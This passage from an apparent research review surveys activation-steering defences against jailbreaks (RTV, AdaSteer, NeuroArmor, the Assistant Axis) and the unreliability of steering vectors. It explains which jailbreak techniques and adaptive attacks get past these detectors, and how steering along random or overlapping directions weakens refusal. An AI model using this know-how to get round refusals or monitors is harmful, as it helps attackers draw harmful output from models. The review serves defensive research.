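2. For a new prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens, at all three layers. This gives a list f of 15 numbers.
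3. Measure how far f is from the average list for harmless prompts and from the average list for harmful ones.
4. Take the smaller distance, and flag the prompt if it exceeds a threshold that 95% of the calibration prompts stay below.

The distance allows for how much each number normally varies:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ is the group's average and Σ its covariance matrix. Suppose two uncorrelated cosines have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02, and a prompt is 0.1 away from the average on both. The first deviation counts as 1 and the second as 5, so the distance is √26, or about 5.1.

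Plain harmful prompts resemble the harmful group, so RTV relies on the model to refuse them. The adaptive jailbreaks fell between the two groups, where there are few ordinary prompts. RTV separated these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an area under the curve of 0.99. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 jailbreaks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, which would be more practical in ordinary use, it caught 81%.

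Layer 18 alone caught 98% of the same jailbreaks, so most of this performance doesn't depend on using several layers. The larger change from JBShield is probably that RTV flags any unusual pattern, so the defender doesn't need examples of the technique.

RTV's generality comes with weaker detection of some techniques. It caught every prompt for five of Zhang and colleagues' nine techniques and 96% of the prompts collected from social media, but only 88% of ordinary optimised suffixes, 72% of AutoDAN's role-play prompts and 58% of PAIR's rewrites. PAIR produces natural-sounding requests whose activations closely resemble those of harmless prompts. JBShield's accuracy on PAIR was 77% on the same model, though that figure also counts harmless prompts it correctly didn't flag.

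Derya and Sunar then tested attackers who knew RTV's design, calibration data and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Because each attack was tested on 100 requests, the true rate could be as high as 14%. They tested only on Llama 3 8B, and their attackers could change only the text of the prompt. Attackers who could edit the model's input vectors have beaten detectors that use the same kind of distance on raw activations, and Derya and Sunar leave open whether such attackers could also beat RTV.

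### Setting the strength for each prompt

AdaSteer, by Zhao and colleagues, has no on–off detector. It steers every prompt, but by an amount that depends on the prompt's own activation:

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

Here v_r pushes towards refusal and v_c towards compliance. The two strengths come from straight lines:

λ_r = w_r × (position along the refusal direction) + b_r

λ_c = w_c × (position along the harmfulness direction) + b_c

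AdaSteer measures both positions from the average activation of harmful requests that the model answered. To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues found how much steering each such request needed before the model refused it, and plotted that amount against the request's position. Requests further from the refusal side needed more steering. They fitted the second line to harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, then adjusted both lines using a small set of jailbreaks kept separate from the test data.

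On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, AdaSteer pushed optimised-suffix prompts and ordinary questions towards refusal almost equally, with λ_r at 0.08 and 0.09. But λ_c averaged 0.01 for the suffix prompts and 0.22 for the ordinary questions, which cancelled much of the push on the ordinary questions. Without v_c, AdaSteer stopped as many jailbreaks on this model, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98% to 74%.

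The formula for the compliance vector has a surprising consequence. With d_r for the refusal direction and d_h for the harmfulness direction, Zhao and colleagues set v_r = d_r and

v_c = d_r (d_r·d_h)

The part in brackets is just a number, so v_c lies along the refusal direction too. The whole intervention is therefore

h′ = h + [λ_r + λ_c (d_r·d_h)] d_r

The harmfulness direction helps determine how far to steer, but the steering moves activations along a single direction. This may explain why replacing v_c with a reversed refusal vector worked nearly as well. On Gemma 2, the reversed vector stopped 91% of jailbreaks, compared with 86% for v_c, and the model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, though the general quality of its answers fell slightly.

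The table shows AdaSteer's results, averaged over seven kinds of attack and two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious. The win rate is how often its answers to ordinary instructions are judged better than the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Model | Attacks stopped, original | Attacks stopped, AdaSteer | Harmless requests answered, original | Harmless requests answered, AdaSteer | Win rate |
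|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 92% | 94% | 98% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 92% | 95% | 91% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 86% | 86% | 93% | 48% |

For the original Llama model, Zhao and colleagues print an average of 38%, but the seven results in the same row average 45%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CAST, an earlier defence that avoids steering harmless prompts by steering only when a detector recognises a harmful request. It stopped 63%, 42% and 34% of the attacks on the three models. Its detector separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but they argue that jailbreaks look too much like harmless requests for it to catch.

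### Comparing a prompt with safe versions of itself

NeuroArmor tries to solve this by comparing each prompt with safe variants of it. To create them, it summarises the prompt's topic and inserts the summary into three templates, such as an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why a model should refuse, and a request for lawful alternatives. The model processes these variants, but the user never sees them.

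The detector then compares the prompt's activation with those of the variants. One of its measurements uses a safety direction v, the average change from harmful prompts to safe ones. If c(x) = h·v / ‖v‖² is a prompt's position along this direction, the gap is

gap = |c(prompt) − average c(variants)|

Suppose the variants are at positions 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the prompt is at −0.30. The gap is 0.55, which would be unusual, since 95% of gaps in the reference data for Llama 3 8B were below 0.42. The detector also compares cosine similarities and measures how widely the prompt and its variants are spread.

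If the detector flags a request, NeuroArmor steers the model towards refusal, or towards a safe and helpful answer when the request is harmless and only looks suspicious. It can either push the activation along the safety direction or move it part of the way to the variants' average.

The table compares its results on Llama 3 8B with those of simpler defences. "Got through" is the share of jailbreaks that the model didn't block. "Harmful" is the share that produced harmful instructions, according to GPT-4.

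| Defence | Jailbreaks that got through | Harmful | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 25.7% | 30.3% |
| NeuroArmor | 1.6% | 0.9% | 22.1% |
| Fixed steering along a safety direction | 23.9% | 18.3% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 26.6% | 17.0% | 9.6% |

NeuroArmor blocks fewer harmless requests than the undefended model because it sometimes steers a needless refusal back towards an answer. But it still blocks 48% of the hardest set, which consists of harmless requests written to look dangerous. Llama Guard blocks far fewer harmless requests overall than NeuroArmor.

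The safe variants matter a lot. Without them, 30% of jailbreaks got through and the model blocked 34% of harmless requests. Even with the full detector, 23% of jailbreaks got through when the correction only pushed along the safety direction, so good detection isn't enough if the correction pushes every prompt in the same direction.

We can't credit all of this to the activations, because NeuroArmor also uses lists of suspicious words, rules that recognise common jailbreak wrappers, and a separate score for conversations that escalate over several turns. It was trained on other prompts from the same jailbreak collection, so its training data probably included most of the techniques in the test. On a separate set of multi-turn attacks, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 14%, a large improvement but well short of the main result. Attackers who took the defence into account succeeded 8–16%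 of the time on Llama and 12–22% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

### Removing the shift that an image causes

When an image turns a refused request into a successful jailbreak, the defender has a natural comparison: the same request without the image. The defence by Wei and colleagues runs both versions and subtracts the text-only activation from the one with the image. It then measures how closely this shift Δh follows a direction d of length 1 from refused prompts to successful jailbreaks:

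score = (Δh·d) / ‖Δh‖

If the score is above 0.2, the defence subtracts (Δh·d)d from the activation at the last token before the answer. For example, if the image shifts the activation by (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The defence removes (3, 0) and keeps (0, 4), which may hold information about what the image shows. Jailbreaks typically scored above 0.3 and harmless prompts below 0.1.

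The direction came from only 50 successful and 50 refused prompts per model. On the dataset where the defence cut attack success on LLaVA 1.5 7B to 12%, it also cut success on two other models, from 72% to 2% and from 32% to 6%. Scores on three tests of ordinary image understanding barely changed. The defence was weaker when only the image carried the harmful meaning, and cut attack success on LLaVA from 67% to 35%. The text-only version is a poor comparison in this case because it no longer contains the harmful request.

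Wei and colleagues also let an attacker with full knowledge of the defence optimise an image patch on 100 prompts. The attacker's success rate reached 14%, compared with 12% for an attacker who ignored the defence. This is encouraging, but first tests of defences have been weak before, including those of JBShield, which is a reason to wait for independent attempts to break this one.

The method can't defend against text-only jailbreaks because there is no image to remove. A defender rarely has the original request without the jailbreak wording, so NeuroArmor has to construct its own comparison.

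### Holding a model near its default character

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to play another character, so another option is to measure how far the model has moved from its usual one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and tricksters. They averaged the activations over each answer. The axis runs from the average over the roles to the average for the model's default character.

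To use the axis as a defence, they set a minimum value τ for an activation's projection onto it. With v as a vector of length 1 along the axis, the rule is

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3 and the rule adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 stays as it is. The same formula therefore determines both whether to steer and how strongly, and it steers the model only when the model has moved too far from its default character. The researchers applied the rule at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

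Lu and colleagues tested the rule on 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. Without any defence, these produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the questions alone. The rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With starting rates in this range, roughly a quarter to a third of the attempts would still succeed. They also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, so the result may slightly overstate how well the rule works.

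The axis measures how unusual a character is more than how harmful it is. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far from its default, but the model was more willing to answer harmful questions as the demon. Across roles, distance from the default correlated moderately with later harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The rule would presumably also make harmless fiction and role-play blander, and none of the four tests would detect this.

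When the researchers instead steered towards the assistant end by a fixed amount, the models often still answered but changed the content. For example, a model asked about disrupting companies that damage the environment suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. For borderline questions, this is more useful than a flat refusal.

### Which defences use a direction for each technique

Only JBShield builds a separate direction for each jailbreak technique. The others use directions for something more general.

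| Defence | Groups compared to build the direction | What decides the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Jailbroken and plain harmful prompts, for each technique; harmful and harmless prompts | Two scores above their thresholds |
| RTV | Harmful and harmless prompts | An unusual pattern of refusal scores (detection only) |
| AdaSteer | Refused and answered harmful requests; harmful and harmless requests that the model answered | Positions along both directions set the strength |
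| NeuroArmor | Harmful prompts and safe variants | Distance from the prompt's own variants, plus text rules |
| Image-shift removal | Refused and successful prompts with images | The image's shift along the direction |
| Assistant Axis | The default character and 275 roles | A projection below the minimum |

The Assistant Axis comes closest to JBShield because it targets one family of jailbreak techniques. But its roles involve no harmful requests, so it captures the general effect of role-play on the model and nothing specific to jailbreaks.

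JBShield's results suggest that using a separate direction for each jailbreak technique adds less than one might expect. Adding only the toxic vector, which is the same for every technique, reduced average attack success from 61% to 13%. Also subtracting the technique's own vector reduced it to 2.6%. The detector also worked on most techniques when Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on a different one. They could test the value of separate directions more directly by replacing the nine jailbreak vectors with one built from all nine techniques and changing nothing else.

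## Side effects and failures of steering

A developer can rely on steering only if it has the intended effect on nearly every prompt, at a strength chosen in advance, without harming the model's other behaviour. Even if steering restores refusal on 95% of jailbreak prompts, an attacker who tries 20 rewordings, each with an independent 5% chance of working, will succeed at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Steering also often harms other behaviour. Ball and colleagues' vectors lowered accuracy on MMLU, and CC-Delta made models worse at following instructions.

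Much of the research on the reliability of steering uses vectors for traits such as sycophancy or corrigibility. Researchers build jailbreak vectors the same way, so these could have similar problems.

### Variation between prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies between individual prompts. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they calculated

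preference = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

where the scores are the model's raw outputs for the two answer tokens. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the preferences. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that it pushes the model the wrong way. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

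The slope can be negative even when the model's answer stays the same, as when steering lowers the preference from 4 to 3. A vector with no connection to the behaviour would raise the preference on roughly half of the questions and lower it on the rest, so a share of negative slopes near 50% may only mean that the vector is useless. But on some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one of them negative, which suggests that the vector consistently had the opposite effect on some of the questions.

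The answer labels caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour in the training data, but the vectors still worked better with one label than with the other.

They also tested whether the vectors still worked when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the average effect was smaller. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is a problem for a defence against jailbreaks, which has to work on prompts designed to make the model behave unusually.

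In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. Steering moved about a third of the prompts the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

They tried seven formats for the training prompts, with different combinations of instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Every format had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But for the same behaviour, different formats produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that vectors can point in different directions and still have similar effects.

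### Predicting whether a vector will work

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector works. One is how closely the individual differences dᵢ agree with their mean v:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, v)

In the earlier two-pair example, the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an agreement of 0.45, while (3, 2) and (3, −2) have an agreement of 0.83. When agreement is low, the mean describes most pairs poorly.

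The other property is how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from activations without it. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' average positions along v, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances, then

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Suppose the averages of the two groups are 2 apart. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2% of bell-shaped data. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and the threshold misclassifies about 31%.

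Datasets with higher agreement and better separation had larger average effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way. Both measurements take little extra computation because they use activations the researchers had already collected to build the vector. But they could be misleading for jailbreak vectors, because a fixed wrapper changes every prompt in much the same way. This would raise both agreement and separation even if the wrapper had no effect on refusal.

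The number of pairs matters too. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared vectors built from random subsets of pairs with a vector built from 500 pairs. On most datasets, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the 500-pair vector, and vectors from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. The vectors that steered best also needed the fewest pairs. By this standard, Ball and colleagues' 282 pairs per technique look sufficient, while JBShield's 30 may be too few. Fewer pairs might be enough, however, when they share a fixed wrapper.

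In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which sparse-autoencoder features steer cleanly. He tested 300 features in each of four models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, by adding each feature's direction to the activations. He then measured whether the feature changed next-word scores consistently across passages, and how much it disturbed other features in a later layer.

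Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, partly predicted both results. The best predictor varied by model, so a developer would have to fit it again for each one. Choosing features using these statistics made steering more consistent in GPT-2 and Pythia, and disturbed other features less in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It helped only a little in Gemma 2 2B. The passages came from Wikipedia, so we don't know whether features that steer cleanly there would also do so on jailbreak prompts.

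### How a small overlap can change refusal

A vector for an unrelated trait can still affect how readily a model refuses. Let r̂ be the refusal direction, with length 1, and let c be the cosine between r̂ and a steering vector v. Adding αv moves the activation along the refusal direction by

(αv)·r̂ = αc‖v‖

Suppose a model refuses when the activation's position along r̂ is above 10, and a harmful request puts it at 12. Adding a vector of length 20, whose cosine with r̂ is −0.15, at strength 1 shifts the position by 1 × (−0.15) × 20 = −3. The position is now 9, so the model answers the request. At half the strength, the position falls only to 10.5 and the model still refuses.

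If the cosine is +0.15 instead, the same calculation moves a harmless request from 8 to 11, and the model refuses it. In both cases, only about 2% of the vector's squared length (0.15²) lies along the refusal direction, so someone inspecting the vector could easily conclude that it is unrelated to refusal.

### Vectors built for other purposes

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, published in July 2026, tests this overlap on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, none meant to control refusal. They steered the models on 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two techniques from *Jailbroken*: a forced opening and a ban on refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

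Steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector and the model. Without a jailbreak technique, the changes were usually below 15 points. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as expected, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them less successful.

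A vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of how strongly it affected attacks with a forced opening. In five of the six models, its cosine similarity with that direction explained 85–91% of the variation in this effect, but in the smallest, Qwen 3B, it explained only 2%. The reported statistics imply that there were only about nine vectors per model, but such a strong relationship in five models would be surprising if it were due to chance.

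The relationship was steeper in larger models. On Qwen 32B, each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with a further drop of about 19 points in attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with about 4 points on Llama 2 7B. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. However, their regression leaves out the vector's length, which also affects the shift αc‖v‖. Longer vectors in the larger models could therefore explain some of the difference.

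They then projected the refusal direction out of each vector before steering with it. In the five models where the cosine predicted the effect, this shrank the average change in attack success by only 15–25%. On Qwen 14B with a forced opening, for example, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Overlap with the refusal direction is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the effect.

The cosine therefore predicts most of the differences between vectors, but only about a fifth of the effect comes directly from the component it measures. Refusal may depend on other directions that these vectors overlap with, which would fit Wollschläger and colleagues' cones. The researchers also suggest that later layers may restore the refusal component.

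Overlap with the refusal direction also affects harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points partly towards refusal, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced them. A vector can therefore lower attack success by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, a possibility that Ball and colleagues' transfer test did not rule out.

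Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied steering that a developer might use to make a model more useful. They built one vector to make models more compliant and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%.

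Both vectors also made the models answer more of 400 plain harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, which is unsurprising because the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is a cleaner test, since Xiong and colleagues built it by comparing requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

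The JSON vector also made Llama 2 more vulnerable to automated attacks. One attack's success rate rose from 77% to 89%. Two others rose from 5 to 7 and from 10 to 13 successes out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

Steering changed the models' word probabilities most at the first few tokens of the answer. A JSON answer starts with a bracket instead of words like "I can't", so the JSON vector may work much like forcing the first tokens of the answer. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues reduced the harm from the compliance vector by including harmful prompts in the data used to build it.

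Steering can weaken refusal even when the vector has no intended meaning. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that steering in arbitrary directions, including random ones, made models answer some harmful requests they normally refuse. But Ball and colleagues found that steering with random vectors stopped many jailbreaks. The results are compatible because the first experiment started with requests the models refused, and the second with jailbreaks that had worked.

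Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain this result well. Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse-autoencoder features, and the 30 that weakened refusal most had an average cosine of only 0.03 with that direction. A small cosine can still matter if the vector is long, but if overlap were the cause, the cosines should all have the same sign, and the seven they list include both positive and negative values. They suggest that steering disrupts the non-linear computation that leads to refusal. Features that weakened refusal for one type of harmful request often had little effect on others, so a safety check with only a few prompts would miss many failures.

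### Removing the sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, argue that a small part of a steering vector causes much of its unreliability. Their analysis starts from a loss L(v), which is low when steering with v makes the model likely to begin its answer with a suitable word, such as "I" for a refusal that begins "I can't". They then ask how the loss changes when v moves a small distance δ in a direction u of length 1:

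L(v + δu) ≈ L(v) + δ(g·u) + ½δ²(uᵀHu)

Here g is the slope of the loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. A direction u is sharp if the curvature uᵀHu is especially large, whether positive or negative. To clean a vector, Azizi and colleagues find the 15 sharpest directions in a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions and project them out of the vector.

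For example, if v = (1, 0.2) and the curvature is 1 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second, the curvature terms are ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5 and ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2. The second coordinate accounts for 4% of the vector's squared length but 80% of the sum of these terms. Removing it leaves (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the original vector.

Sharp directions are mostly those in which later layers turn a small change in the activation into a large change in the word scores. Azizi and colleagues argue that this amplification varies between prompts, so the sharp component pushes each prompt unpredictably. They derive where the curvature comes from but don't prove that the push goes the wrong way, so that claim depends on the experiments.

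The first set of experiments is not very convincing. It covered four behaviours at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 36 combinations in all. When the researchers steered with only the sharp component, the model preferred the wrong first word on 53–100% of evaluations. But random directions gave 60–86% in most cases, so this test doesn't clearly show that sharp directions are worse than random ones. The measure, as defined, also doesn't subtract the model's preference before steering.

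The tests on longer answers are stronger. The cleaned vector did better than the ordinary one in all 25 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The table shows how often two of the models refused harmful requests when steered with vectors meant to increase refusal, with ranges covering different layers.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
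| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

Steering with the cleaned vector raised refusal rates above those of the unsteered model, so cleaning must do more than weaken the steering. It also does more than flip the vector's direction, since reversing the ordinary vector at one layer of Qwen gave 68% refusals, below both the unsteered model and the cleaned vector. Weaker steering could explain the results for sycophancy, where the cleaned vector mainly reduced the damage that steering did to the model's honesty.

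The size of the improvement may be due as much to poor ordinary vectors as to sharp directions. A refusal vector that makes a model refuse less is unusually poor, since Arditi and colleagues easily increased refusal in 13 models. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs, and Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 pairs vary widely from sample to sample. Repeating the comparison with at least 150 pairs would show whether cleaning still helps a well-estimated vector.

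The best number of directions to remove also varied. On Qwen, removing one direction raised refusal from 44% to 90%. For sycophancy on Llama, removing five worked best, and removing 25 made the results worse. Cleaning a vector also makes it more effective when someone reverses it to weaken refusal, so cleaning improves control in general but improves safety only when the developer uses it for that purpose.

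### Models and prompts in the evidence

Most of these studies used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and short, single-turn prompts.

| Study | Models | Test prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Two, 7B and 14B | Multiple-choice questions | Scores of the two answer tokens |
| Braun and colleagues | One, 7B | Multiple-choice questions | Scores of the two answer tokens |
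| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Six, 3B to 32B | Harmful and harmless requests, two jailbreak techniques | GPT-4o-mini |
| Xiong and colleagues | Three, 7B to 8B | Harmful requests, three automated attacks | HarmBench classifier |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Several families, 3B to 70B | Harmful requests | Qwen 3 8B |
| Azizi and colleagues | Three, 7B to 8B | Prompts for four behaviours | First-word probabilities, classifiers and keywords |

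The few results on larger models don't suggest that size solves the problem. Korznikov and colleagues found weakened refusal in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average change in attack success under a ban on refusal phrases grew steadily from 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 17.9 at 32 billion. With a forced opening, the change rose from 1.4 points to 20.6 at 14 billion, then fell to 12.7 at 32 billion. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis rule caused no overall loss of ability at 32 and 70 billion parameters, but it steers only some of the time.

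Models that reason at length before answering could be harder to steer reliably. Azizi and colleagues measured the gap between the word probabilities of steered and unsteered models as the answer grew longer. On Mistral 7B, the gap grew by a factor of 3.8 over 100 tokens with the ordinary vector and 2.5 with the cleaned one. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so if the gap kept growing, a short test would understate the side effects.

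None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models, which are closed. The models in the table are older and much less capable, and their safety training may differ.

The automated scoring adds uncertainty. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, the unsteered Mistral model refused 12% of harmful requests according to a keyword-based method and 52% according to a language-model judge. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 answers that their judge had marked as harmful and agreed with 94 of them, but this check doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed.
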